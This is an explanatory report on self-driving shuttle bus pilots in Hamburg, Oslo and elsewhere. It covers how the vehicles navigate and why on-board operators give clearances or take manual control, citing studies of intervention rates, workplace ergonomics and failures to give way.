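# Self-driving shuttle buses in public transport pilots: what on-board operators do and why they override the automation

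## What an automated shuttle is and what the person on board does

An automated shuttle is a small electric bus, usually built for up to about 15 people, that drives itself at low speed along a mapped route or within a mapped area. Since the mid-2010s, transport companies, cities and universities have run these shuttles on public roads, mostly as pilots over short distances, such as from a railway station to a company site or around a campus. Nearly all of these pilots have had an operator on board who watches the automation and can stop the vehicle or drive it. This person is commonly called a safety operator, safety driver, steward or attendant, and a project in Michigan used "safety conductor".

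A van parked on the route is a common reason for the operator to step in. The shuttle stops a few metres short of the van. Many shuttles from this period then stay there, because their software cannot plan a path round an obstacle. The Ann Arbor Observer, a local magazine, reported that the Michigan shuttle sounded its horn every fifteen seconds while it waited. The operator switches to manual mode, steers round the van with a hand-held controller, returns the shuttle to its path and switches back to automated mode.

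Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024), in *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, list driving past wrongly parked vehicles among the typical interventions in two of the three pilots they studied in and around Hamburg. In one of the two, in the small town of Lauenburg, operators controlled the shuttle with an Xbox gamepad that hung round their neck. In interviews for *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* (2022), operators in two Bavarian towns, Kelheim and Kronach, also named badly parked cars as one of the most frequent causes of unplanned stops. The last step of the manoeuvre was awkward there because the bus could resume only from a precise position on its line. Operators found that position with a joystick, an on-board display and a good deal of practice.

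### How the vehicle finds its way and why it brakes so readily

Most European pilots use one of two French models, the EasyMile EZ10 or the Navya Arma. The trade journal METRO Magazine reported that a 2017 Navya shuttle had no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator because its maker intended it primarily for automated driving. It could drive itself only on a route that the project had fully mapped beforehand.

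*Automation, public transport and Mobility as a Service* (Soteropoulos, Bruck and colleagues, 2023) describes the mapping for a second-generation EZ10 in Wusterhausen/Dosse, a small town in Brandenburg. Before the service opened, staff drove the route manually many times while the vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, scanned the surroundings. The software stored fixed shapes, such as the corners of buildings, as landmarks. In service, it compares what the roof-mounted lidar detects with the stored map and combines the result with satellite positioning, inertial sensors and odometry (a measurement of distance travelled). A correction signal from a ground station makes the satellite position more accurate. Mcity, a University of Michigan research partnership that put two Navya shuttles on campus roads in 2018, aimed for an accuracy of one to two centimetres by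 this method. The Ann Arbor Observer reported that, after snowfall, the tracks of one run matched those of the run before.

The method needs objects to measure against. Part of one street in Wusterhausen had no buildings beside it, so the project fixed three signs to lampposts as artificial landmarks. The signs had to hang about three metres up because the roof sensor covers only a narrow band at that height. Satellite and mobile signals can also drop out. A Navya shuttle ran at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte in 2023, and *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* (Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues, 2024) lists signal loss as a cause of manual driving there. The operator drove until the signal came back.

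Once it has determined its position, the shuttle follows a pre-programmed line called the virtual rail, much like a tram on its track. In Wusterhausen the software could not shift the line while driving, so any car parked across it blocked the service. German law requires vehicles to keep right, which ruled out a line down the middle of the road. The town therefore banned stopping on one side of the street and marked out parking bays on the other. EasyMile approved the service only after the project had made the route changes the company had specified. In the Hamburg suburb of Bergedorf, however, third-generation EZ10s could pass some obstacles by themselves inside a predefined area, although Schrank and colleagues still record operators there taking the controls when an obstacle lay close to the virtual rail.

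A separate set of sensors detects obstacles. The Wusterhausen vehicle had four safety lidars at a height of 35 centimetres that together covered 360 degrees. The software draws a safety zone round the vehicle and along its path, and the shuttle slows down or stops if an object is inside it. *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) explains that the software calculates a deceleration whenever it registers a risk of collision, a deviation from the planned line or an intrusion into the zone. Several independent braking systems can carry out the deceleration. The Navya shuttle that ran in Las Vegas in 2017 was programmed to stop 9.8 feet (about three metres) from any obstacle, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

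A shuttle that works like this drives defensively even when there is no hazard, because it brakes mainly in response to where objects are around it. A human driver who meets an oncoming car in a narrow street judges that it will keep to its side and carries on. Soteropoulos and colleagues report that in Wusterhausen an oncoming car entered the shuttle's safety zone on any road of standard width, and the shuttle braked every time. It also braked when a driver overtook and cut in ahead. It could not move aside, so it could only slow down. The software in the Norwegian pilots that Pokorny and colleagues studied did not learn on the road, and it could fail in situations outside its training.

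The shuttles are also slow by design. The EZ10 in Wusterhausen could reach 45 km/h but was approved for 20 and ran at no more than 15. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at a fairly firm deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a vehicle stops from 15 km/h in about 3 metres and from 30 km/h in about 12. A faster shuttle would therefore need a longer safety zone, which more people and cars would enter. Pokorny and colleagues watched several hundred hours of video from Norwegian streets and describe the resulting driving style as defensive. In their account, the shuttles drive slowly, always keep to the same line and strictly follow traffic rules. Some other drivers responded by overtaking them where it was dangerous or illegal.

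### What the automation level means

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a shuttle, this means a particular route and limits on speed, weather and traffic. Navya gave Mcity some of the limits, such as the range of operating temperatures, the steepest gradient and the maximum load. Mcity worked out others on a closed test track, where it sent cyclists, pedestrians and cars towards the shuttle from different directions. It then chose a route of about a mile where other traffic would not exceed 25 mph, and decided not to run the shuttle in snow or heavy rain. Conductors shut the service down once the windscreen wipers had to run continuously.

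Conditions in such a domain change, for example when a construction site alters the road or a hedge grows into the safety zone. Both caused problems for an EZ10 that ran in mixed traffic in the Swiss town of Zug in 2019, as did pollen on the sensors, heavy rain, traffic lights and left turns. Soteropoulos and colleagues give these difficulties as the reason safety drivers had to be on board.

SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from 0, no automation, to 5. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while a person supervises constantly. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task under defined conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, so nobody needs to be ready to take over as long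 as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on where or when it can drive.

Sources assign three different levels of automation to much the same shuttles. EasyMile classifies its EZ10 as Level 4. Soteropoulos and colleagues reject that and classify it as Level 2, because it steers and controls its speed on a specially prepared route, usually with an operator on board. Pokorny and colleagues assign Level 3 to all but one of the Norwegian pilots up to August 2021, because a person on board stood ready to take over. Golchin and colleagues describe the Navya shuttle in Charlotte as Level 4 by design but often Level 3 in practice.

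Most of this disagreement is about what the number describes. SAE's standard assigns a level according to what the maker designed the system to do, so a Level 4 design keeps its label while a person supervises the trial. Researchers who write 2 or 3 are describing the actual service. Level 2 seems to describe the operator's work better. A Level 3 system is supposed to detect its own limits and signal that it needs a person to step in. Shuttle operators respond to such signals, but, as Schrank and colleagues point out, they also break off a manoeuvre on their own initiative when the automation makes an error, which they can do only if they watch all the time. The fit is imperfect because the shuttles also stop by themselves and wait for a person, which is unexpected in a driver-assistance system.

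### The operator's duties

Operators spend most of their time watching. In Kelheim and Kronach, they constantly monitored the surroundings through the windows and mirrors, much as a bus driver does, and also watched a display of the vehicle's position. Mcity described its conductors as "mentally driving" and limited their shifts to about four hours, three of them on the route, because people in that position grow tired or bored. At certain points the shuttle stops until the operator has checked the traffic and let it continue. The operator can also stop the vehicle at any time, with an emergency button if necessary, and drives it by hand when the automation cannot go on.

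Operators in the two Bavarian towns cleaned sensors, cleared small obstacles off the road, and passed faults they could not fix to the manufacturer's technical support. They also dealt with other road users, for example by waving hesitant drivers past or asking a car owner not to park in the same place again.

Operators also look after passengers. Many were tourists on their first automated ride, and some were anxious. One operator would ask them whether it was their first time and then claim that it was his first time too. The bus often stopped for no visible reason, and passengers then turned to the operator for an explanation. Operators had to make sure that everyone wore a seat belt because the bus could brake abruptly, and they did not allow eating or drinking in case someone choked. *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* reports that 55 per cent of the members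 of the public questioned chose "informant" as the operator's central role and 22.5 per cent chose "supervisor", so people outside the job appear to notice the explaining more than the driving.

The training indicates how much skill the driving takes. Conductors in Michigan first had at least three two-hour sessions in manual mode on the test track to practise getting round obstacles, parallel parking and positioning the shuttle on its route. They then had at least four sessions in automated mode. Mcity and a Navya expert both had to approve trainees before they began two weeks of training on the real route. Conductors returned to the track at least every quarter to practise manual driving. In Kelheim and Kronach, the training lasted two weeks and was renewed yearly.

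Shuttle developers had not planned for the on-board operator's work to be a permanent job. Schrank and colleagues found that in all three Hamburg pilots, the operator's workplace was retrofitted to a vehicle that in theory needed no human fallback.

### Kinds of intervention and how researchers count them

An intervention is any operator input that changes what the vehicle does. Interventions vary widely, and the most minor is a clearance. The shuttle waits, the operator checks that the way is clear and confirms on a screen or with a button, and the automation drives on. In Bergedorf, operators gave clearance at intersections, roundabouts and traffic signals, and after abrupt automated braking. In Hamburg's HafenCity district, where the shuttles came from the German engineering company IAV, operators gave clearance for automated lane changes.

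When operators stop the vehicle, they overrule the automation but do not take over the steering. In a manual override, they drive the shuttle themselves. Often this lasts only long enough to get round a parked car, but it can cover a longer stretch. In Lauenburg, operators drove manually to let oncoming traffic pass and to reach the stopping area at the town's main transport hub. In Charlotte, a fault code could require the operator to drive manually to the next safe stop.

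Operators sometimes override the automation before anything has gone wrong. In Kelheim and Kronach, operators knew where the bus would stop by design, looked into the junction ahead and switched to manual mode if they could safely continue without stopping. In the Norwegian town of Ski, operators took over when they saw a pedestrian ahead, to avoid a needless stop. Operators base these proactive overrides on what they expect the automation to do, and nobody finds out whether they were right because they have already taken over.

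Many studies instead count disengagements, which are occasions when automated driving ends during a trip. Disengagements and interventions overlap only partly. A clearance, for example, is an intervention but not a disengagement, because the automation stays in charge of driving throughout. Golchin and colleagues count as disengagements both system errors and manual switch-offs by the operator, including cases where the operator drove through a signalised junction by hand so that the shuttle would not stop at a green light.

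Researchers usually express the amount of human help in one of three ways:

- Interventions per hour: the number of interventions divided by the hours of operation.
- Interventions per kilometre: the same number divided by the distance travelled.
- Share of time in automated mode: the time under automated control divided by the total time, as a percentage.

Interventions per hour equal interventions per kilometre multiplied by average speed in kilometres per hour. Suppose a route has two spots per kilometre where the operator must help. The operator will intervene 12 times an hour if the shuttle averages 6 km/h and 24 times if it averages 12 km/h, even though the street and the shuttle's weaknesses are the same. Comparisons between vehicles of different speeds should therefore state which rate they use.

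The share of time driven manually depends on how time at a standstill is counted. Schrank and colleagues counted it separately in their Hamburg observations, so the automated and manual shares do not add up to 100 per cent. The service providers in Kelheim and Kronach told researchers that their buses ran in manual mode about half the time, but the figure has no stated method. The share also barely reflects clearances, because each takes only a moment and leaves the vehicle in automated mode. Operators in Bergedorf could therefore intervene 30 times an hour while driving manually only about 6 per cent of the time.

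### How many pilots there have been in Europe

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to list every European pilot. Their inventory, *Automated buses in Europe* (Hagenzieker, Boersma and colleagues, 2021), contains 118, including 32 in France, 12 in Germany and 9 in Norway. The EZ10 was used in 59 of them and the Navya Arma in 35. Eight projects were running in 2015, 18 in 2016 and 55 in 2019, counting each project in every year it ran. The researchers say the inventory is incomplete, and it has little information on later developments because the searches ended in January 2020.

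Most of the routes were no longer than 1,500 metres. All the projects required a steward on board except the ParkShuttle at Rivium in Rotterdam, which finds its position from magnets in the road surface. Two private tests in Oslo and Salzburg also ran without a steward. Hagenzieker and colleagues found project reports or research publications for 39 of the 118 projects, and published research for only 14. Most of the information in the inventory came from press overviews of pilots that were about to start or already running.

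## Three pilots around Hamburg: what operators did and how often

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied operators in three pilots in and around Hamburg. HEAT (Hamburg Electric Autonomous Transportation) ran in the HafenCity district, RealLabHH in the suburb of Bergedorf and TaBuLa in the small town of Lauenburg on the Elbe. They rode along on 32 trips and noted when the operator intervened, how long the shuttle spent in each mode and how much mental effort the operators reported. Schrank, Kettwich and colleagues presented these counts at a conference in *Highly automated yet highly controlled* (2022). The group also interviewed nine operators in October 2021, three from each pilot, and Schrank and colleagues later published the interviews together with the counts.

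### The routes and what operators did on them

HEAT ran from October 2020 to December 2021 with two shuttles that IAV built solely for the project. They drove a 1.8-kilometre ring in HafenCity, a new district of flats, offices and cultural venues with many pedestrians, cyclists and tourists. The shuttles travelled at up to 25 km/h and, in the final stage, served five stops to a fixed timetable. Operators typically took over to pass wrongly parked vehicles, keep a greater distance from an obstacle or fit in with heavy traffic. The other typical intervention was approving an automated lane change.

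*Automated Shuttles on the Way to Manufacturing Readiness*, from the manufacturer IAV, describes a plan to raise the shuttle's top speed in stages to 50 km/h and to run it without an operator on board in the last phase, in 2021. HEAT ended in December 2021 with a top speed of 25 km/h and an operator still on board.

RealLabHH ran from July 2020 to December 2021 with three third-generation EZ10s at up to 18 km/h. The shuttles had no fixed route, and passengers ordered rides to or from a transport hub through a residential area with narrow, often one-way streets, cobblestones and thick greenery. Operators typically intervened in three situations. They cleared the shuttle to proceed at junctions and traffic signals, and after it had braked abruptly, for example because something was close to it. They drove manually when an obstacle lay close to the virtual rail.

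TaBuLa carried passengers in Lauenburg from October 2019 to November 2021 in shuttles made by Navya. The project's final report, *Endbericht des Projektes TaBuLa* (Gertz, Maaß and colleagues, 2021), describes the route as a 2.45-kilometre ring through an old town with steep slopes, sharp turns and narrow cobbled lanes. The shuttle had a top speed of 18 km/h but averaged about 5 km/h. A lap took 26 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for an ordinary bus on a largely parallel line. Navya was the only manufacturer prepared to attempt the route, and its vehicle needed four-wheel drive for the slopes.

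The town changed the street for the shuttle, which needed a lane at least 2.7 metres wide, including its safety zone. Workers painted yellow lines to keep parked cars in order and to widen some lanes to three metres. Two sets of traffic lights sent their status to the shuttle by radio. A phone on board automatically called the bollards at the edge of the old town to lower them.

At places the shuttle still could not handle on its own, the project programmed an "operator stop", where the shuttle always halted and waited for clearance. The project had aimed for no more than five such stops on the hardest route and ended with three. Other interventions depended on the traffic. Operators drove manually to let oncoming vehicles pass, to get around wrongly parked vehicles and to reach the stopping area at the town's bus station.

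The shuttle also stopped when both its satellite signal and its lidar data were poor. The satellite signal was often too weak for automated driving under trees and in narrow lanes, so the shuttle had to rely on lidar there. Gertz and colleagues write that these stops happened too often for a dependable service.

The service also could not run without an operator on board. Between October 2019 and the end of 2020 it was due to run on 310 days but ran on only 137. Pandemic lockdowns caused 55 of the lost days, a lack of operators 43, and technical faults 27. The project had three trained drivers but was still short of staff at times, because the shuttle needed a lot of attention and its attendants needed an extra qualification. Another 20 days were lost during the investigation of an accident that injured an attendant. The project had originally planned to carry passengers without attendants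 from January 2020, but neither the law nor the technology allowed it that year.

Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2022) found in *On-board operators' workplaces in real-world laboratories* that operators in the three pilots had much the same tasks, even though the vehicles and streets differed. How often and for how long they had to act varied a great deal.

### What the observers counted

The table gives the results from the 32 rides. Its figures for time at stops or at rest are 100 per cent minus automated and manual time.

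| | HEAT | RealLabHH | TaBuLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | IAV | EasyMile EZ10 | Navya Autonom Shuttle |
| Observed rides | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Average length of a ride (minutes) | 18.12 | 18.91 | 23.75 |
| Manual interventions per hour | 6.43 | 30.00 | 22.74 |
| Time in automated mode | 51.06% | 61.42% | 80.53% |
| Time in manual mode | 17.78% | 6.37% | 12.37% |
| Time at stops or at rest | 31.16% | 32.21% | 7.10% |
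| Time-critical events, as a share of recorded events | 10.00% | 15.17% | 6.98% |
| Mental effort, rated from 0 to 150 | 79.41 | 55.00 | 55.00 |

The rides total only about ten hours: 5.1 in HafenCity (HEAT), 3.5 in Bergedorf (RealLabHH) and 1.6 in Lauenburg (TaBuLa). Multiplying these hours by the hourly rates gives about 33, 104 and 36 interventions. If interventions occur independently, the 95 per cent range for the true hourly rate is roughly 4 to 9 for HEAT, 25 to 36 for RealLabHH and 16 to 31 for TaBuLa. HEAT's lower rate is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between RealLabHH and TaBuLa could be.

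The uncertainty is larger than these ranges show, because interventions are not independent. A van parked on the ring all morning causes an intervention on every lap. The results from four rides in Lauenburg, possibly on the same day, may reflect that day's parking more than the shuttle's performance.

The table also can't be used to rank the vehicles, because each pilot combined one make of shuttle with one set of streets and one group of operators, and any of these could explain a difference between pilots. The EZ10 may have needed more help than the IAV shuttle, or Bergedorf may have had more junctions at which the project required a clearance. The rides do show that in all three places, a shuttle that its maker had designed to drive without a human fallback needed a person's help several times an hour.

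Time at a standstill also affects the comparison. A shuttle that waits longer for passengers or for a clearance has a lower automated share of the whole ride, even if it drives itself just as well. TaBuLa, in Lauenburg, had by far the highest share of automated time, at about 81 per cent, but its shuttles stood still for only 7 per cent of the ride, against nearly a third in the other two pilots. As a share of the time in motion, automated driving was highest in RealLabHH, in Bergedorf, at about 91 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in TaBuLa and 74 per cent in the HafenCity pilot.

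Few of the recorded events were urgent. The observers logged 290 events, more than the number of interventions, and about 35 of them were time-critical, based on the percentages in the table. Safety-criticality ratings averaged between 1.6 and 1.9 on a scale from 1 (not critical at all) to 5. Operators therefore seem to have mostly kept the service moving rather than prevented collisions. They may still be needed for safety, since ten hours of observation is far too short to capture rare dangerous events.

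### How long an intervention lasted

Schrank and colleagues do not report the length of individual interventions, but the table allows an estimate. The manual share of an hour, converted into seconds and divided by the number of interventions in that hour, gives an average length:

- HEAT: 17.78 per cent of 3,600 seconds is 640 seconds. Divided by 6.43 interventions, that is about 100 seconds each.
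- RealLabHH: 6.37 per cent is 229 seconds. Divided by 30 interventions, that is about 8 seconds each.
- TaBuLa: 12.37 per cent is 445 seconds. Divided by 22.74 interventions, that is about 20 seconds each.

These figures hold only if all the manual time came from counted interventions. They are also averages over all interventions, including clearances, which involve no manual driving. This matters most in Bergedorf, where two of the three typical interventions were clearances. If two thirds of the 30 interventions an hour there were clearances, the other ten would have been manual overrides lasting about 23 seconds each, about the same as the estimate for Lauenburg.

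An average can also hide very unequal lengths. Ten interventions of 10 seconds and one of 1,000 seconds average 100 seconds. HEAT's rides varied widely in length, with a mean of 18 minutes and a standard deviation of 14, so a few long stretches of manual driving could account for much of the average intervention length. Even so, 100 seconds is a long time to spend getting round one parked car. It fits better with operators keeping control for a whole stretch of busy street, as they would when driving by hand to fit in with heavy traffic.

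HEAT's operators intervened least often but for longest, and they reported the most effort. They rated it 79 on a scale from 0 ("absolutely no effort") to 150 ("beyond extreme effort"), compared with 55 in the other two pilots. Operators rated the job in general rather than a particular ride, so the ratings are not evidence that long interventions caused the effort. HEAT's faster shuttles and the many pedestrians and cyclists on its streets could also explain it. Looking after passengers is a less likely explanation, because HEAT's operators usually worked in pairs, and one drove while the other attended to them.

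The hourly number of interventions was a poor guide to effort in these pilots. Bergedorf had nearly five times HEAT's rate but a much lower effort rating. A clearance takes only a glance and the press of a button, which is less demanding than driving a bus by joystick among cyclists for a minute and a half, or watching for the moment when that becomes necessary.

The definition of an intervention matters just as much, as two accounts of Lauenburg show. Gertz and colleagues write that operators intervened little and that, by the end of 2020, the shuttle could complete individual laps without unplanned intervention. The DLR observers counted nearly 23 interventions an hour. Their four rides lasted about as long as four laps, which would mean nine interventions per lap, or one about every 270 metres.

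Both accounts can be true. The final report refers to the best laps and leaves out planned interventions, and the three operator stops alone would add three of those per lap. Traffic in the old town may also have been heavier on the days the observers came. But someone who read only the final report would get a very different picture of the operator's day.

Operators gave little weight to clearances. For the final report, the project interviewed nine operators from Lauenburg and other German pilots about their main activities on a ride. Seven mentioned anticipatory driving, six mentioned answering passengers' questions, and only one mentioned giving clearance at operator stops. So most of them thought of themselves as driving, although the automation had control most of the time.

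### Workplaces added afterwards

The retrofitted workplaces had screens and controls around the existing passenger seats but no seat for the operator. The passenger seats did not face the controls, and an operator sitting in one could miss something in the traffic. Operators therefore stood, and sometimes had to lean over the seats to see a screen or reach a button.

HEAT had a fixed control station. A central screen showed video from the cameras, two outer screens replaced the side mirrors, and another display showed the vehicle's speed and condition. The operator steered with a joystick attached to the station. In Bergedorf, the joystick was part of a heavy control box that hung from the operator's neck, and the screens were spread around the cabin. In Lauenburg, operators wore a game controller around the neck and had one main screen with a map, the shuttle's path, its sensor data and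 a list of recent events and errors.

A controller on a strap stays within reach wherever the operator stands, but it strains the neck and shoulders. In a 2017 collision in Las Vegas, the controller was not within the operator's reach. Operators in Bergedorf and Lauenburg agreed much more strongly than those at HEAT that their job was physically demanding, and only they complained in the interviews about having to stand. Standing for a whole shift adds to the fatigue that *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025) examined in eight operators.

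The nine operators rated their workplaces in questionnaires, and the next table gives the average ratings. Higher numbers are better in every row except physical demands.

| Rating | HEAT | RealLabHH | TaBuLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics (1 to 5) | 1.44 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| Physical demands (1 to 5) | 1.78 | 3.44 | 3.11 |
| System transparency (1 to 5) | 1.73 | 2.33 | 4.60 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.69 | 2.63 | 4.17 |
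| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.20 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

System transparency here means how clearly operators could see the shuttle's state and why it acted as it did. Trust means how much they relied on the system and its controls to work properly.

Each average comes from three operators, so Schrank and colleagues describe the ratings without testing them statistically. If one operator moved from one end of the five-point scale to the other, the average would shift by 1.33 points. The gap between HEAT and TaBuLa in ergonomics is about that size, so one satisfied operator in Lauenburg could in principle account for it. The gap in transparency is nearly three points, which is too large for one person to produce.

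The difference could still come from experience. The Lauenburg operators had been in the job for 29 months on average, including training, compared with about eight months at HEAT and six in Bergedorf. After two years, people may have learned to read a display that a newcomer would find obscure. One of the nine said it had taken three months to learn the system. The interviews took place only once, so they cannot show whether the display was clearer or the operators were more practised at reading it. Operators who dislike a system may also leave, and those who remain will then tend to rate it well.

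Operators were more negative in the interviews than in the questionnaires, particularly about ergonomics. Two raters sorted 87 statements about the workplaces and judged 65 of them negative. They judged 40 of the 41 statements on ergonomics negative, including all 16 from Lauenburg, where operators had given almost every display and control the highest possible mark for suitability. These results are compatible, because a game controller can be a very good device for steering a shuttle and still be unpleasant to wear while standing for hours.

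The complaints are more useful than the averages. One operator's report is enough to identify a badly placed button, but answers from nine people cannot show how common these problems were in other pilots.

### How the interface affects what operators notice and do

To intervene well, an operator has to notice a problem, work out what the automation is about to do and reach the right control in time. Workplace design can make each of these steps harder.

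Operators in Bergedorf gave clearance on a touch display to their right, next to the door. They had to check the traffic before confirming a manoeuvre, but had to turn away from the road to use the display. One compared the constant turning between devices to a ballet performance. With up to 30 interventions an hour, many of them clearances, even brief turns add up to a good deal of time with eyes off the road. Schrank and colleagues recommend placing a clearance button in the direction the operator has to look.

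Operators can also miss things on a screen that faces the right way. HEAT's operators gave the central video screen a middling mark, and the researchers suggest enlarging it so that operators can recognise small objects on the road ahead. In Bergedorf, operators rated a wide-angle camera well because it showed the area directly in front of the shuttle, which they could not otherwise see. They gave the two sensor-data screens below-average marks. Raw sensor data may not help much when an operator needs to know quickly whether the shuttle has detected a particular cyclist.

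Transparency matters most when the shuttle stops for no visible reason. Attendants in several German pilots told Gertz and colleagues that the sensors registered grass, hedges and falling leaves as obstacles. If the display shows that a branch triggered the braking, the operator can give clearance at once. Without that information, the operator has to search the surroundings for an obstacle that may not exist, or risk sending the shuttle towards a real one. The display can also show that the automation has missed an object, so the operator knows to brake before the shuttle gets close. Schrank, Kettwich and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting the Shuttles' Automation*, name the transparency of the automation's decisions as one of the main differences between the three workplaces.

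These effects are plausible, but the Hamburg study did not measure them. It recorded no reaction times or errors and did not compare two displays in the same vehicle. More direct evidence comes from remote supervision, where *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by people monitoring automated vehicles. The test included vehicles that stayed put after a traffic light had turned green or stopped without any indication why, much like the stops that shuttle operators describe. If the same holds on board, part of any difference in intervention rates between pilots comes from the displays rather than the driving. DLR's *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025) reports that targeted information also improves passengers' understanding.

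The layout of the controls affects how quickly operators can act and whether they press the right button. At HEAT, an operator had to stretch to reach the turn indicators. In Lauenburg, the emergency button was so close that one operator often hit it by accident with an elbow or shoulder, which could have alerted the control centre or the emergency services. On the island of Sylt, passengers in a cramped shuttle sometimes caught the joystick with a foot and set off an emergency stop. Schrank and colleagues advise putting the takeover button close to the joystick and making the button for automated driving look different from the on/off switch.

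Handing control back to the automation can be difficult too, as it was in Kelheim and Kronach. The researchers suggest showing the intended path as a line while the operator drives by hand. They also recommend detailed error messages, so that operators can clear a fault through the interface without restarting the whole system.

Operators also lacked feedback from the manufacturers about faults. HEAT's operators reported every incident to the control centre, but one complained that the manufacturer's answers never reached them, so they could not learn what had caused an error or how to avoid it. In Lauenburg, some faults took weeks to analyse. The project partners there noted that Navya expected information about daily operations but gave none in return, and that its control centre was sometimes unstaffed at weekends.

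## Oslo and Ski: cautious driving in ordinary traffic

The Hamburg researchers counted interventions from inside the shuttles, while researchers in Norway filmed shuttles from the street and recorded how the vehicle reacted, who was near it and who gave way before an intervention. The Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics (TØI) did most of this work, in pilots that Ruter, the Oslo region's public transport authority, ran with the operating company Holo.

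### How the researchers filmed the shuttles

TØI's researchers mount a camera on a lamppost or signpost and leave it running for days or weeks. Software takes a still picture whenever something crosses a chosen spot in the frame. The researchers pick out the pictures that show a shuttle and, for each one, cut a short clip of the whole manoeuvre. They watch each clip and note what the shuttle did, how hard it braked, who else was there and whether everyone followed the traffic rules.

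Most of the figures come from three places. On the Oslo waterfront, two Navya shuttles ran on a 1.2-kilometre route from May to November 2019. For *Interact or counteract?*, De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) had two trained coders classify every encounter at five points along the route. For *Performance of automated shuttles at signalized intersections*, Pokorny, Skender and colleagues (2021) filmed Navya shuttles at three junctions with traffic lights in Rådhusgata, a street in central Oslo, on six days in August and September 2020. Their 189 hours of video contain 408 shuttle passages. In Ski, a commuter town south of Oslo, TØI filmed two automated vans in 2021. *Video-observations* (Pokorny, 2022) reports 956 passages in 328 hours there.

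Footage from a lamppost camera shows errors that may be missing from an operator's log, such as a shuttle driving on when it should have given way, but it shows much less of what the operator does. In Rådhusgata the researchers had no disengagement records, so they identified takeovers by visible movement in the cabin, and in some cases could write only that the operator had probably taken over. Speeds were also too low for the usual measures of a near miss, such as the time left before two road users would collide, so the videos are better evidence of how the shuttles behaved than of how dangerous they were.

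### Stops that ended with the operator driving

The shuttles reacted correctly in most encounters, and TØI recorded no accidents. The difficulties came from stops that were too hard, too early or unnecessary. In one clip, a shuttle brakes for a bird. More often, the shuttles reacted to a person or car close to their programmed path but not on it. In Rådhusgata and the streets leading into it, shuttles stopped for cars parked on the left, although they had room to pass, and for cyclists in the cycle lane.

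An unnecessary stop delays the shuttle by only a few seconds if it then drives on by itself. But Pokorny and colleagues found that the shuttles often had trouble restarting after a hard stop, and then the operator had to take over.

The traffic lights in Rådhusgata sent their status to the shuttle by radio. This worked well when the shuttle approached in the middle of a phase. It slowed down for a red light and sometimes sped up to catch a green one. Problems arose when the light changed from green to red as the shuttle neared the stop line, especially if someone nearby did something unusual at the same moment. The shuttle then sometimes stopped hard just inside the junction and reversed, and sometimes stayed where it was until the operator drove it away.

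The left turn from Kirkegata into Rådhusgata caused the most trouble of this kind. The shuttle stopped halfway through the turn 11 times in 96 passages for someone who was not in its way, such as a pedestrian standing near the crossing, one who had already crossed, or cyclists waiting inside the junction for their own green light. When the lights changed, the shuttle was blocking the cross traffic. One of these stops lasted two and a half minutes while other road users steered round the shuttle. Another four times, the shuttle was right to stop but braked so hard or waited so long that the operator had to drive it out of the junction.

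The shuttles were slow to set off even in a normal start. After the light turned green, a waiting shuttle took an average of 5.7 seconds to move at one junction and 4.4 seconds at another, and the longest wait was 17 seconds. The researchers suspect that some of the longest delays resulted from an earlier hard stop.

The researchers had planned to compare the shuttle with and without the radio link. In early July 2020, before the link was in place, operators found that the shuttle stopped unexpectedly at the lights and behaved unpredictably. They judged this risky and drove manually, so the researchers could not film any automated driving without the link. The decision was sensible, but it left no baseline for measuring how much the link helped.

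Sometimes the shuttle stopped for a pedestrian, cyclist or driver, who also stopped because they could not tell what it was going to do. Two human drivers would settle this with a glance or a wave, but the shuttle could do neither, so the operator usually ended the wait by taking over and driving.

### Braking too readily and still failing to give way

The shuttles that stopped unnecessarily for pedestrians also sometimes drove on when pedestrians had priority. On the Oslo waterfront in 2019, De Ceunynck and colleagues counted how often the shuttles gave way where the rules required it, and did the same for ordinary drivers using eight-hour samples of video. The table shows how often each group failed to give way.

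| Situation | Shuttles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossings at the Vippetangen junction | 20 of 78 (26%) | 25 of 81 (31%) |
| Pedestrian crossing at the cruise terminal | 16 of 32 (50%) | 41 of 82 (50%) |
| Right turn across the path of a cyclist going straight on, Vippetangen | 23 of 61 (38%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

None of the differences between shuttles and human drivers is statistically significant, and nine right turns by human drivers are too few for a useful comparison. At the crossings, the shuttles seem to have broken traffic rules about as often as the local drivers. De Ceunynck and colleagues still call the rates unacceptable, because an automated vehicle should rarely if ever break the rules.

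The failure rate depends partly on how researchers code the shuttle's decisions. In Rådhusgata in 2020, the shuttle drove on in 13 of 31 encounters with pedestrians at one crossing. Pokorny and colleagues judged eight of those decisions correct, because the pedestrian was still too far away or showed no clear intention of crossing, and the other five possible errors. The failure rate is 16 per cent if only those five count as failures and 42 per cent if all 13 do.

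A shuttle can make both kinds of error because braking for a close object only requires measuring whether something is inside the safety zone, while giving way requires predicting whether the person at the kerb will step out. According to De Ceunynck and colleagues, the Navya software did try to anticipate what others would do, with the safety zone as an additional check. But people in traffic show their intentions through eye contact, gestures and changes of pace, which automated vehicles normally cannot interpret. The shuttle can therefore stop for a pedestrian who is walking along the edge of the road with no intention of crossing, and may not react to one who is waiting to cross at the kerb, outside the zone.

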